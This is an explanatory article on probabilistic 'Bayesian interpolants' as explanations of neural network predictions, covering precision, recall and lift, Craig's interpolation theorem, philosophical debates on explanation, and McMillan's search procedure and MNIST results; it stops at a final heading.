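# Probabilistic formulas as explanations of neural network predictions, and how their precision and simplicity are measured

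## What is a formula over hidden-layer features, and why might it explain a prediction?

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as images, into categories by doing arithmetic on thousands or even billions of numbers. A person who reads through the arithmetic learns almost nothing about why the network classified one image as a seven and another as a one. One response is to look for a short logical formula about a few of the quantities inside the network, chosen so that the network nearly always makes the same prediction when the formula holds. *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (McMillan, 2020) proposes formulas of this kind as explanations. The name "Bayesian interpolant" comes from a notion in mathematical logic that people who prove software correct were already using as a form of explanation.

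A neural network computes in layers. The first layer is the input, such as the brightness of each of the 784 pixels in a small picture of a handwritten digit. Each later layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from numbers in the previous layer. Typically the unit multiplies each of those numbers by a constant, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The last layer of a digit classifier has ten units, one per digit, and the network predicts the digit whose unit has the highest activation. The layers between the first and last are called hidden layers, and a hidden-layer feature is any quantity the network computes in these layers, usually the activation of one unit. One hidden layer in McMillan's digit network has 4,732 units.

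Once training has fixed the constants, the image determines every activation and therefore the prediction. The probabilities come only from how often different images occur.

An atomic predicate is a statement about one feature with no logical connective in it, such as "unit 76 is at least 3.5". McMillan's atomic predicates compare one quantity with one constant, using ≤, ≥ or =, and a formula joins a finite number of them with "and". Logicians call the result a conjunction and its parts conjuncts. One of McMillan's examples concerns two units in the second layer:

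v₂,₄₂ ≤ 0.2 ∧ v₂,₇₆ ≥ 3.5

To check whether an image satisfies this formula, we run the network on it and look up the activations of units 42 and 76. An image with activations of 0.1 and 4.0, respectively, satisfies the formula, but one with 0.1 and 3.1 does not, because every conjunct has to hold. The other units in the layer can take any values. The notation M ⊨ φ means that M, the full record of pixels, activations and prediction for one input, satisfies the formula φ.

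The premise and conclusion of the inference can be written in the same language. The premise A is a very long conjunction that gives the exact value of every pixel, and the conclusion B is the single statement "the prediction is seven". The candidate explanation I is a formula about the hidden-layer features between them.

### One table of counts

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 of 10,000 images as sevens. A formula I holds for 125 of the 10,000 images, and the network classifies 123 of those 125 as sevens.

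| | Network predicts seven | Network predicts another digit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula true | 123 | 2 | 125 |
| Formula false | 877 | 8,998 | 9,875 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures of such a formula are ratios of these counts, except for support, which is a count itself.

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of inputs satisfying the formula that get the prediction | 123 / 125 = 0.984 |
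| Recall | share of inputs getting the prediction that satisfy the formula | 123 / 1,000 = 0.123 |
| Coverage | share of all inputs that satisfy the formula | 125 / 10,000 = 0.0125 |
| Support | number of inputs in the dataset that satisfy the formula | 125 |
| Base rate | share of all inputs that get the prediction | 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1 |
| Lift | precision divided by base rate | 0.984 / 0.1 = 9.84 |

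Precision is P(B | I), the probability of B given I, and recall is P(I | B). In this example, precision is high because the network very probably predicts seven when the formula holds. Recall is low because the formula is false for 877 of the 1,000 sevens. Low recall isn't necessarily a defect, since people write sevens in several ways and a formula that explains the prediction on one image need not explain it on all of them.

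The base rate matters because a formula can have high precision and still explain nothing. If a network labels 98% of all emails harmless, a formula unrelated to the label will also have a precision of about 0.98, and a lift of about 1. In the digit example, the network predicts "seven" for one image in ten, so no formula for that prediction can have a lift above 10, and 9.84 is close to that maximum.

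Precision times coverage equals recall times base rate, because both products give the share of inputs for which both the formula and the prediction hold (0.0123 here). Adding a conjunct can only remove images from the set that satisfies the formula, so it can never raise coverage or recall. It may raise or lower precision, depending on which images it removes.

These counts are invented, but they are close to real results. For a group of images that the network classified as sevens, the formulas McMillan found had, on average, 3.2 conjuncts, a precision of 0.982 and a recall of 0.123.

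Precision in this sense depends on what the network predicts, not on the true labels. If five of the 123 images were actually badly written 1s that the network mistook for 7s, the precision would still be 0.984. A formula can therefore explain a wrong answer as well as a right one, which is useful because wrong answers are often the ones people want explained. McMillan's network classified 98.2% of its test images correctly, which matches the average precision of 0.982 only by coincidence. Accuracy compares the network's predictions with the true labels, while precision compares a formula with the network's predictions.

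### Craig's theorem

So far the formula is only a good predictor of a predictor. The argument for calling it an explanation starts from a theorem about logical implication. The logician William Craig introduced interpolation in 1957, according to Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (2026) in a notice for a book on the subject. The theorem states that if A implies B, then there is a formula I, an interpolant, that meets three conditions:

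- A implies I.
- I implies B.
- I contains only vocabulary that A and B share.

The vocabulary here means the symbols for particular facts, properties or things, as opposed to logical words like "and" and "not". A footnote in van Benthem's *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) reports, from personal communication, that Craig first tried to work out how to find the strongest consequence of a theory using only part of its vocabulary, and proved the interpolation theorem as the next best thing.

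*Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter, 2025) gives a small example in which "p and q₁" implies "if q₂ then p". If p means "it is raining", q₁ means "it is Tuesday" and q₂ means "the bus is late", then "it is raining and it is Tuesday" implies "if the bus is late, it is raining". The interpolant is p, the only symbol that occurs on both sides. It omits Tuesday and the bus and keeps the reason the implication holds. Any other interpolant is equivalent to p, because the only other candidates that use just p are "not p", a formula that is always true and a formula that is always false. The always-true formula does not imply the conclusion, and the other two do not follow from the premise.

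An implication often has several interpolants. The formula "p and q and r" implies "if s, then p or q", and Koopmann and colleagues list four interpolants: "p and q", p alone, q alone, and "p or q". All four meet Craig's conditions. A preference for short formulas would favour p alone and q alone over the two compounds, but it gives no reason to choose between them. Logic therefore does not single out one explanation here, even though the example involves no probabilities or networks.

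Another obstacle to applying the theorem to a network is that the premise describes an image's pixels, while the conclusion is about an output digit. Because the two share no vocabulary, Craig's third condition, read literally, allows only the always-true formula and the always-false one as interpolants, and neither explains the prediction. McMillan instead lets the investigator choose the vocabulary, typically the features of one hidden layer, and requires only that A make I probable and that I make B probable. Van Benthem asks whether Craig's theorem itself has a softer version, with interpolants that allow exceptions or hold only with some probability, but leaves the question open.

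### What program verification gets from interpolants

Program verification means trying to prove that a program meets its specification. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) uses the example of a program for the Fibonacci sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The program starts with a = 0 and b = 1. Each pass through its loop sets a to b, and b to the sum of the old a and b. The aim is to prove that a is never negative at the end, however many passes the loop makes.

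Nobody can check every number of passes separately, so the verifier looks for a loop invariant, a statement that holds at the start, stays true through any further pass, and guarantees the result. Here, "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0" works. The more obvious candidate, a ≥ 0 alone, is true in every actual run but is not an invariant, because a pass that began with a = 0 and b = −1 would make a negative.

Invariants are hard to guess, but interpolation supplies candidates. For example, a run with exactly two passes can be split after the first. Formula A describes everything before the split, and formula B states that the rest of the run ends with a non-negative a. Because a and b change as the program runs, each successive value needs its own symbol. A and B then share only the symbols for the program's state at the split, which Rümmer calls "exactly the right set". An interpolant is a statement about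 that state, such as b ≥ 1.

Another interpolant is "a = 1 and b = 1". It also meets all three of Craig's conditions, but it describes only one moment of one run, and b is 2 after the next pass. The shorter statement b ≥ 1 stays true for as long as the program runs. It is not quite an invariant by itself, because a pass from a = −5 and b = 1 would leave b at −4, but it becomes one when combined with a ≥ 0. So the interpolant from a single two-pass run contains most of what is needed for a proof about all runs.

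This is what McMillan means when he asks that an interpolant be simple and use the right vocabulary. Simplicity guards against overfitting, where a formula fits one case too closely to hold in others. The vocabulary condition removes concepts irrelevant to the conclusion. McMillan published an interpolation algorithm for checking hardware in 2003, and *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited* (Beyer, Lee and Wendler, 2025) still describes it as state of the art in that field.

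In a network, the counterpart of "a = 1 and b = 1" is the conjunction that gives the exact activation of every unit in a hidden layer. If each layer feeds only the next one, those activations determine the output, so the formula implies the prediction with certainty. But it has thousands of conjuncts and will hold for hardly any image except the one it came from. A formula about three of 4,732 units that held for many other images of sevens would be much more like "b ≥ 1".

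### Is an interpolant an explanation?

Verifiers can judge interpolants by whether the proofs succeed. The claim that an interpolant *explains* something is philosophical, and McMillan credits it to Jaakko Hintikka and Ilpo Halonen's *Interpolation as Explanation* (1999). They argued that if F implies G, an interpolant in a suitable standard form is a kind of explanation of why, because it summarises how the situation F describes interacts with the one G describes, and so shows how G follows from F. Logicians still talk this way, and *Computation and Size of Interpolants for Hybrid Modal Logics*, for instance, describes an interpolant as often "a useful explanation" of why an implication is valid.

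Hintikka and Halonen then extended the idea from implications to facts, where explaining a fact means deriving it from a background theory and information about the situation. If the concepts of the theory and of the situation can be told apart, the interpolation theorem applies in two ways and yields two explanations, each with its own general law. For example, suppose a copper wire gets longer when heated. The theory is that copper is a metal and that metals expand when heated. The situation is that this wire is copper, that someone heated it, and that it came from a kitchen drawer. An interpolant between the theory and the rest of the argument is "copper expands when heated", which omits the concept of a metal. An interpolant on the side of the situation is "this wire is copper and someone heated it", which omits the drawer. Both seem like things a person might say when asked why the wire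 got longer.

The problem lies in the initial supposition that explaining a fact means deriving it from general laws and particular circumstances. This view is the Deductive-Nomological model, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* credits Carl Hempel with its most influential statement. By the time Halonen and Hintikka published a fuller theory of explanation in 2005, many philosophers had given up the model. In *And Away from a Theory of Explanation Itself*, Christopher Hitchcock (2005) found three good ideas in the new theory and thought that followers of Hempel ought to welcome it. But he judged that it did little to illuminate explanation in science or everyday life, because it keeps the limits of the deductive framework, to which philosophers already had a standard set of counterexamples.

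The best known of these is about a flagpole. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and the derivation seems to explain the length. But we can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, and nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height, so deriving a fact is not enough to explain it.

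Interpolants don't remove this difficulty. Craig's theorem provides an interpolant for the bad derivation as well as the good one, because its conditions concern implication and vocabulary, not what produces what. Hintikka (2012) acknowledged in *Logical Explanations* that most contemporary philosophers would regard the phrase "logical explanation" as little better than an oxymoron, and that if explaining an event means pointing out its cause, pure logic has little to do with it.

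A network computes its hidden activations after it receives the image and before it produces the prediction. An investigator who takes the formula's vocabulary from a hidden layer therefore adds, by hand, the direction that the flagpole argument lacks. This rules out the analogue of explaining the pole by its shadow. But as McMillan concedes, the formula could still be about units that merely vary along with the ones that produce the output.

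## How does a probability threshold turn a formula into an explanation?

McMillan's definition needs a premise A, a conclusion B, a set of features V and a threshold α between 0 and 1. A formula I is a (V, α)-interpolant if it mentions no feature outside V and meets two conditions:

- P(I | A) ≥ α
- P(B | I) ≥ α

In words, I is probably true when A is true, and B is probably true when I is true. McMillan requires both conditional probabilities to be well defined, which on the usual definition means that neither A nor I has probability zero. In his example, V is the set of units in the second layer. The formula about units 42 and 76 is true of the image and has a precision of 0.95 for "seven", so it is a (V, 0.95)-interpolant.

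A stricter definition adds a minimum recall, γ. A (V, α, γ)-interpolant is a (V, α)-interpolant for which P(I | B) ≥ γ. Recall roughly indicates how likely the formula is to apply to inputs other than the one under study. McMillan wants a minimum because a precision measured on only a few inputs is weak evidence.

Neither definition requires the formula to be simple, so a conjunction of 4,000 atomic predicates can still be an interpolant. McMillan measures simplicity by counting the atomic predicates in a formula, and his search procedure keeps that number low.

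### Who chooses the vocabulary?

In Craig's theorem, the symbols that A and B share determine the vocabulary. McMillan can let the investigator choose the vocabulary V because the probability distribution over inputs and the network's arithmetic together link A to B even when they share no symbols. He asks for a V that "we consider to be causally intermediate" between premise and conclusion. In the documentation of Nnitp, his software for finding interpolants, V need only be "in some way intermediate".

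Interpolation can use numbers without this change. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (Batz, Katoen and Orhan, 2025) replaces true-or-false formulas with expressions that have numerical values, and replaces "implies" with "is at most". The interpolant lies between two such expressions and uses only the variables that both contain. In one example, the lower expression depends on x and y and the upper one on x and z. When x is not negative, the smallest interpolant is 2x and the largest is 3x + 1. At x = 1, the lower expression is therefore at most 2 and the upper one at least 4, whatever y and z are. Craig's rule still holds here because the numbers are the values of the formulas, whereas McMillan's formulas are still true or false and his numbers measure how reliably one leads to the next.

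Writing the network's arithmetic into one of the formulas also restores the rule for a network. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) uses one formula for the input and another for the whole network plus the statement that it does *not* make the prediction. The two can't both be true, and the variables they share are the input features, so the interpolant is about the input. If the first formula also contained the arithmetic up to some hidden layer, and the second only the rest, the shared variables would be that layer's activations. Rümmer similarly splits a program run after its first pass. But somebody would still have to decide where to split the network, so choosing V by hand departs less from Craig than it seems to.

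The choice of V needs some care. If V contains the prediction itself, "the prediction is seven" is an interpolant with perfect precision and recall. If V contains the pixels, the premise itself is an interpolant. Output units are hardly better than the prediction. In a network whose ten outputs are probabilities that add up to one, "the output for seven is above 0.5" guarantees the prediction but explains almost nothing about how the network reached it.

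### The first condition, for a single image

When A gives every pixel of one image and the network has no randomness in it, A settles every activation. The formula is then simply true or false of that image, and P(I | A) is either 1 or 0. A threshold of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.99 come to the same thing here: the formula has to be true of the image. (McMillan makes sure that the image is in the dataset, since otherwise A would have a frequency of zero and the ratio would be undefined.)

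This condition is weak, but it rules out some formulas. A precise formula about sevens with a crossbar can't explain the prediction for a seven without one. The condition also excludes formulas that are never true, which a purely logical definition can accidentally allow. Labbaf and colleagues define an explanation of a class as a formula that only inputs in that class satisfy, and an impossible formula meets that definition because no input satisfies it. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) added the requirement that the formula be satisfiable.

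P(I | A) can fall between 0 and 1 only when A covers many inputs, such as "the image came from this scanner", or when one formula serves as the premise for another. For a single image it is either 0 or 1, so any other difference between a good formula and a bad one has to come from precision, recall and simplicity.

### Chaining the two conditions

Why have two conditions at all? In logic, if A implies I and I implies B, then A implies B, and the interpolant is a step in a proof. McMillan wants a statistical counterpart, which he calls a naive proof. It goes like this:

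P(B | A) ≥ P(B and I | A) = P(I | A) × P(B | A and I)

The inequality holds because "B and I" can't be more probable than B alone, and the equality is the ordinary rule for the probability of a conjunction. Now assume that A and B are independent given I, meaning that once we know I is true, learning A doesn't change the probability of B. Then P(B | A and I) equals P(B | I), both factors are at least α, and so

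P(B | A) ≥ α²

With α = 0.95 this gives 0.9025, and the value is lower for longer chains. McMillan also builds explanations in two stages, from pixels to hidden units and from hidden units to the prediction. He estimates their precision at about α⁴, or 0.92 when α is 0.98, but the precision he measured was higher, at 0.996.

Both the paper and the Nnitp documentation reverse the conditional probability in the α² result, writing it as P(A | B) ≥ α². P(A | B) is the probability that the input was this particular image, given that the network predicted seven. If the dataset contains 1,000 different images that the network classifies as sevens, this probability is 0.001.

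McMillan calls the independence assumption "unwarranted", and without it the bound can fail completely. Suppose 100 inputs satisfy I, and the network predicts B for 95 of them, so the precision P(B | I) is 0.95. Let A be a premise true of exactly the other five. Every input satisfying A also satisfies I, so P(I | A) = 1. But the network predicts B for none of these five inputs, so P(B | A) = 0.

This is not a freak case. Amarger, Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Constraint Propagation with Imprecise Conditional Probabilities*, studied chains of rules with exceptions, and pointed out that without some such assumption P(B | A) can be anything from 0 to 1 as soon as the second rule has exceptions. They also give the best lower bound available when we know how much of I the premise A takes up. In the notation used here it is

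P(B | A) ≥ P(I | A) × max(0, 1 − (1 − P(B | I)) / P(A | I))

The fraction compares the share of exceptions among the inputs satisfying I with the share that satisfy A. If A covers only five of the 100 inputs, all five can be exceptions, so the bound is 0. If A covers 20, at most five can be exceptions, so the bound is 0.75. If it covers 50, the bound is 0.9. A formula with a few exceptions therefore gives a strong guarantee about large groups of the inputs that satisfy it, but no guarantee about groups no larger than the number of exceptions.

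The smallest possible group is a single image. If the network classifies that image as a seven and the formula has exceptions, the independence assumption is false, because P(B | A and I) is 1 while P(B | I) is only 0.95. This error is harmless because nobody needs a bound on P(B | A) after seeing the network's prediction.

If the network classifies one of the other five images as a one, the formula is still true of that image and still has a precision of 0.95 for "seven". It therefore meets the definition of a (V, 0.95)-interpolant between the image and a prediction the network did not make. Another formula might be true of the same image and have a precision of 0.95 for "one", and the definition would accept both. McMillan avoids this in practice by always taking B from the network's actual output. It would be cleaner to add a third condition to the definition, that B is true of the input.

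### Formulas that pass without explaining anything

The always-true formula uses no features, so it fits any V. Its precision equals the base rate, so it meets the threshold whenever the base rate is at least α. For the email filter that labels 98% of emails harmless, it is a (V, 0.95)-interpolant for "harmless". Requiring a minimum recall doesn't rule it out, since its recall is 1, and no formula is simpler. McMillan's search procedure starts from this formula and adds conjuncts only while the precision is below α, so on such a filter it would add none.

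The same thing happens with Anchors, a method that looks for short, precise rules about input features. Seldon, which distributes a version of it, warns in its documentation that the rule may come back empty, with a coverage of 1, and that this can be typical of very imbalanced datasets. Seldon interprets an empty rule to mean that no particular subset of features is needed for the prediction to hold. That is a fair description of the filter, but it does little to explain why the filter classified a particular email as it did.

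Philosophers had this argument about explanation in general decades earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel held that a statistical explanation is good to the extent that it makes the outcome highly probable, which is close to what α measures. Wesley Salmon objected that explanation depends on whether a factor changes the probability. His best-known example is a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. "He is male and takes the pills" makes the outcome certain, but the pills do not affect its probability.

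A minimum lift above 1 would exclude the always-true formula, whose lift is 1. Setting α above the base rate has much the same effect, since the lift is then at least α divided by the base rate. But neither requirement would exclude the irrelevant conjunct about the pills. In a population of men and women, "male and takes the pills" has a lift above 1 because "male" raises the probability of not becoming pregnant. Each conjunct has to be checked by comparing the formula with and without it. "Male" alone is just as precise and shorter, so a preference for simplicity removes the pills. It also removes a useless conjunct from a formula about a network, such as "unit 9 is at least 0" when unit 9 replaces every negative total with zero, because dropping that conjunct leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

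Salmon went further and dropped the requirement of high probability. On his account, a factor that raises the chance of recovery from an infection to only 0.2 can help to explain why a patient recovered. This is harder to accept for a neural network. Salmon's reason was that some processes are truly random, so two patients can match on every relevant factor and yet only one recovers. In an ordinary network, the activations determine the prediction, so there is always some further factor that distinguishes the inputs that receive it from those that don't. A formula with a precision of 0.2 omits most of what determines the prediction, which seems a good reason to keep a high threshold and also require relevance.

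The formula that gives the exact activation of every unit in a hidden layer is the opposite extreme from the always-true formula. It has perfect precision and the highest possible lift, but it holds for only one image if no two images produce the same activations. The table compares it with some other degenerate formulas. Except in the first row, the figures are for a network that classifies 1,000 of 10,000 images as sevens.

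| Formula | Atomic predicates | Precision | Recall | Lift | What excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true (email filter) | 0 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | Minimum lift |
| "The prediction is seven" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Choice of V |
| Exact activations of all 4,732 units | 4,732 | 1 | 0.001 | 10 | Minimum recall, or a limit on length |
| Exact activation of one unit, shared by no other image | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 10 | Minimum recall |
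| Exact activations for every seven, joined by "or" | 4,732,000 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Limit on length |

The one-unit formula shows why γ is needed as well as a preference for short formulas. Activations are decimal numbers, so a statement like "unit 42 is exactly 0.13724" may well be true of only one image in the dataset. That formula is as short as possible and has no exceptions, but it only identifies that image. The formula in the last row has the opposite problem. It lists all the sevens and passes every test except length. McMillan's formula language has no "or", so it can't express this list, but he suggests decision trees as a possible extension, and a large enough tree could express it.

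### What a minimum recall demands

The degenerate formulas with low recall also have low coverage, and the two are tied together. Precision times coverage equals recall times base rate, so

recall = precision × coverage / base rate

Lift is precision divided by base rate, so recall is also lift times coverage. For the formula in the table of counts, recall is 9.84 × 0.0125 = 0.123.

Rearranged, the identity gives the minimum coverage a formula needs to meet a given γ. Because precision can't exceed 1, coverage must be at least γ times the base rate. With γ = 0.1 and a base rate of 0.1, the formula must hold for at least 1% of inputs, or 100 images out of 10,000, which is a reasonable number for estimating precision. But if the network makes some prediction for only ten of the 10,000 images, a formula that holds for just one of those ten meets the same γ. McMillan introduced the minimum recall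 to ensure statistical significance. It doesn't do so for rare predictions, but a minimum support would.

The identity also sets an upper limit on coverage. Recall can't exceed 1, so a formula's coverage can't exceed the prediction's base rate divided by the formula's precision. A formula for "seven" with a precision of 0.984 can hold for at most 10.2% of the images. Comparing the coverage of formulas for common and rare predictions makes little sense without allowing for this limit.

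### A threshold of one

Setting α to 1 nearly restores logical implication, where I implies B without exception. If A has a probability above zero, and P(I | A) and P(B | I) are both 1, then P(B | A) is also 1, without assuming independence. A can therefore no longer be filled with exceptions, as it was in the earlier example.

An event of probability zero can still happen. Suppose we pick a number at random between 0 and 1, where I is "the number is between 0 and 1", B is "the number is not exactly 0.5", and A is "the number is exactly 0.5". I is true whenever A is, so P(I | A) = 1, and P(B | I) = 1 as well, but B is false when A is true. *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities* (Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo, 2015) uses a theory of probability that allows conditions of probability zero, and in that theory these two probabilities of 1 put no constraint on P(B | A). If inputs can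 vary continuously, a single input typically has probability zero. A finite dataset removes this difficulty, but a precision of 1 then means only that the dataset contains no exceptions.

The logical version has no probability threshold. Kolárik and colleagues require that every possible input satisfying the formula get the prediction, including inputs that no dataset contains. The narrowest such explanation fixes each feature at its exact value, so it covers only the input itself. Labbaf and colleagues found this case in practice when they compared five interpolation algorithms on networks for heart-attack risk, obesity and handwritten digits. The algorithm that produces the logically strongest formulas kept every feature at its original value on all three. For the digits, it returned an average of 927 equalities and inequalities per image.

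The three middling algorithms did free every pixel, with an average of 209 inequalities per explanation, and the one that produces the weakest formulas needed about 67,000. On the heart-attack network, which has 13 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units, an exhaustive clean-up cut one algorithm's formulas from 51 inequalities to 3.8 on average, but raised the time from 0.04 seconds to almost 17. On the digit network, the same clean-up exceeded the two-hour limit. Kolárik and colleagues have since made the method fast enough for deeper networks, partly by fixing some hidden units in the on or off state they have for the input being explained. They describe the resulting formulas as still "large and complex".

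McMillan's formulas for sevens have about three atomic predicates. The comparison with 209 is loose, because his predicates are about hidden units in a different network and each of the 209 can combine many pixels in one inequality. He also accepts about two exceptions in every hundred inputs that satisfy the formula, while the logical methods allow none.

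## How is such a formula found, and what did the search find on handwritten digits?

The hidden layer that McMillan searched has 4,732 units. Even if each unit had only one possible lower bound and one possible upper bound, there would be about 140 billion ways to choose three of them, so no search can try every short formula. McMillan instead builds the conjunction one bound at a time, trying every unit for each bound. He considered standard learning methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Users of these methods can trade some recall for precision, but can't ask for the most precise formula of a given length and recall.

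### Finding one bound

McMillan's first procedure finds a single atomic predicate. It uses fractiles, which are cut-offs with at least a chosen share of cases on one side. The median, for example, is the fractile for one half.

To set a lower bound on a unit, the procedure takes all the images in the dataset that the network classifies as sevens. It finds the greatest constant c for which at least a share γ of those images have an activation of c or more. Any higher constant would break the recall condition. If the image under study has an activation below c, the procedure lowers c to that activation, because otherwise the formula would be false of the image. So

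c = min(lower fractile of A at α, lower fractile of B at γ)

For a single image, the fractile of A is that image's activation, whatever α is. Upper bounds work the same way, with "max" in place of "min" and upper fractiles in place of lower ones. The procedure then computes the precision of all the bounds, two for each unit, and keeps the most precise.

In an invented dataset of 16 images and two units, the network classifies images a to h as sevens and i to p as other digits.

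| Seven | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Other digit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 2 | i | 7 | 8 |
| b | 9 | 3 | j | 5 | 7 |
| c | 8 | 1 | k | 4 | 3 |
| d | 6 | 4 | l | 3 | 2 |
| e | 5 | 2 | m | 1 | 4 |
| f | 6 | 6 | n | 2 | 9 |
| g | 3 | 1 | o | 1 | 6 |
| h | 2 | 5 | p | 4 | 5 |

Suppose we want to explain the prediction for image a, with γ = 0.75. Each bound must hold for at least six of the eight sevens. Six of them have a unit 1 activation of at least 5, but only five reach 6, so the lower bound on unit 1 is 5. Image a satisfies this bound because its unit 1 activation is 7. The other three bounds are found the same way.

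| Bound | Sevens that satisfy it | Other digits that satisfy it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 ≥ 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Unit 1 ≤ 7 | 6 | 8 | 0.43 |
| Unit 2 ≥ 2 | 6 | 8 | 0.43 |
| Unit 2 ≤ 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |

The procedure returns "unit 1 ≥ 5". For image h, it would instead return "unit 2 ≤ 5", the best bound for that image, with a precision of 0.64. Unit 1 has an activation of only 2 on h, so its lower bound would have to drop to 2, where its precision is 0.57.

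The procedure considers only the tightest permitted bound on each unit, and the tightest isn't always the most precise. In the table, "unit 2 ≥ 2" has a precision of 0.43, while the looser "unit 2 ≥ 1" is true of all 16 images and so has a precision of 0.5. McMillan acknowledges this but argues that the shortcut is a good heuristic, because precision generally rises as recall falls.

### Adding more bounds

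One bound is rarely precise enough. McMillan's second procedure starts from the always-true formula and repeats three steps:

1. Run the first procedure and join the bound it returns to the formula.
2. Discard every image that doesn't satisfy the formula so far.
3. Multiply γ by a factor μ, which is below 1.

The procedure stops when the precision reaches α or the formula reaches a maximum length. Discarding images focuses the next search on the remaining exceptions, and lowering γ allows tighter bounds that can remove them.

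In the example, let α = 0.95 and μ = 0.9. After the first bound, eight images remain: the sevens a to f, and the exceptions i and j. The new γ is 0.675, so the next bound must hold for at least five of the six remaining sevens. "Unit 2 ≤ 4" holds for exactly five of them and for neither exception. The next best candidate, "unit 1 ≥ 6", still lets in image i. The procedure therefore returns

unit 1 ≥ 5 ∧ unit 2 ≤ 4

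with a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/8, or 0.625.

That recall is below the 0.75 we started with because γ applies separately to each new bound, and only to the sevens that satisfy the earlier bounds. In the definition of a (V, α, γ)-interpolant, γ is instead a minimum for the whole formula. With McMillan's settings of γ = 0.55 and μ = 0.9, a formula with three bounds is guaranteed to keep only about 12% of the sevens in the search data (0.55 × 0.495 × 0.4455).

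The procedure also never replaces an earlier bound, so it can miss a shorter or more precise formula. If it stops because of the length limit, the formula's precision may be below α, in which case the formula isn't an interpolant.

McMillan points out that requiring both high precision and high recall would amount to training a new classifier on the network's hidden features, and the result would no longer be simple. He also mentions other kinds of formula, such as bounds on weighted sums of several units, and suggests that existing learning methods might find interpolants if their users reduced the penalty for missing a seven.

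### The experiment on handwritten digits

McMillan tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. He trained a five-layer network on the 60,000 training images, and it classified 98.2% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

| Layer | What each unit computes | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input | The brightness of one pixel | 784 |
| 2. Convolution | A weighted sum over one 3 × 3 patch of pixels, using one of 28 sets of weights | 18,928 |
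| 3. Max-pooling | The largest value in a 2 × 2 block of layer 2 | 4,732 |
| 4. Fully connected | A weighted sum of all of layer 3, with negative totals replaced by zero | 128 |
| 5. Output | The network's score for one digit | 10 |

McMillan took the vocabulary from layer 3. This layer has a quarter as many units as layer 2, and each unit still depends on only a 4 × 4 patch of the image, so a person can see where in the picture a formula applies. The search used the first 20,000 training images, with α = 0.98, γ = 0.55 and μ = 0.9. To avoid picking flattering cases, he chose the digits seven, five and three before he saw the data, and displayed the formulas for the first ten training images that the network put in each class.

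For the digit seven, this search produced formulas with an average of 3.2 conjuncts, an average precision of 0.982 and an average recall of 0.123. Threes, which have a more complex shape, typically needed three or four units. McMillan doesn't state whether the averages for seven come from the images used in the search or from new ones, though a larger run on test images also gave a precision of about 0.98.

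The recall is close to the 12% that the settings guarantee for three bounds, so it reflects the choice of γ and μ at least as much as how the network recognises sevens.

McMillan concludes that three units out of 4,732 are enough to predict the outcome with 98% precision. That precision applies only to inputs that satisfy the formula, so three units are far from enough to replace the network.

### What happens when the recall demand changes

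The larger run covered 1,000 images, the first 100 that the network assigned to each of the ten digits. McMillan kept α at 0.98, varied γ and μ, and measured the resulting formulas on the test images.

Raising γ produced formulas with higher recall and more conjuncts. Looser bounds admitted more images of other digits, so the formulas needed more conjuncts to reach the target precision.

Precision on the test images rose slightly with recall, even though requiring higher recall usually lowers precision. McMillan attributes this to overfitting. When γ is low, the search can settle on a formula that is true of only a few images, and such a formula can be precise on those images by luck.

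The arithmetic makes this plausible. The 20,000 search images include about 2,000 sevens. If γ were 0.1, the first bound could reduce them to 200 and the second to 18. The search chooses among 9,464 bounds at each step, and some may well exclude all the other digits from such a small group by chance. With γ at 0.55, three bounds leave at least 240 sevens, so this is much less likely to happen by chance.

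Precision, however, peaked at intermediate settings, perhaps because precision on the training images fell slightly as recall and length increased. McMillan found the best balance at γ = 0.55 and μ = 0.9, which gave around 3.3 conjuncts and a precision of about 0.98. He chose these settings using the test results, which slightly inflates the precision, but precision varied so little across the settings that the effect must be small.

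### From hidden units to pixels

A formula about three pooled units shows roughly which parts of an image matter, but it is hard to tell what the units respond to. Some of them use weights that look like edge or line detectors, yet the formulas apply them to dark regions with no stroke. McMillan suggests that the network may be using these features opportunistically, for purposes they aren't best suited to.

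To get a more readable explanation, McMillan ran the search again, from the hidden layer back to the pixels. Suppose one conjunct of the hidden-layer formula is "unit 76 is at least 3.5". This conjunct becomes the new conclusion B, and the vocabulary becomes the 16 pixels in the patch that unit 76 depends on. The search then finds a few bounds on those pixels that are true of the image and make the conjunct probable. After doing this for every conjunct, McMillan joins the pixel bounds into one formula. The image satisfies this pixel formula, which makes the hidden-layer formula probable, which makes the prediction probable. He calls this chain a sequence interpolant.

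Restricting each search to one patch makes use of how the network is wired. A pixel outside the patch can't affect the unit, so any link the search found between them would be only a correlation and might not hold on other images.

The pixel formulas used an average of 12.4 of the 784 pixels. For sevens, the bounds typically marked the sharp corner at the upper right, with bright pixels along the two strokes and dark ones above and to the left. For fives, the most prominent feature was the horizontal stroke at the top, except in two oddly formed digits. For threes, it was the three horizontal segments. McMillan invites readers to test the formulas by trying to draw a realistic, centred picture of another digit that passes through all the bright points and avoids the dark ones. Computing both formulas for an image took an average of 2.8 seconds on an eight-core processor.

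### A precision of 0.996

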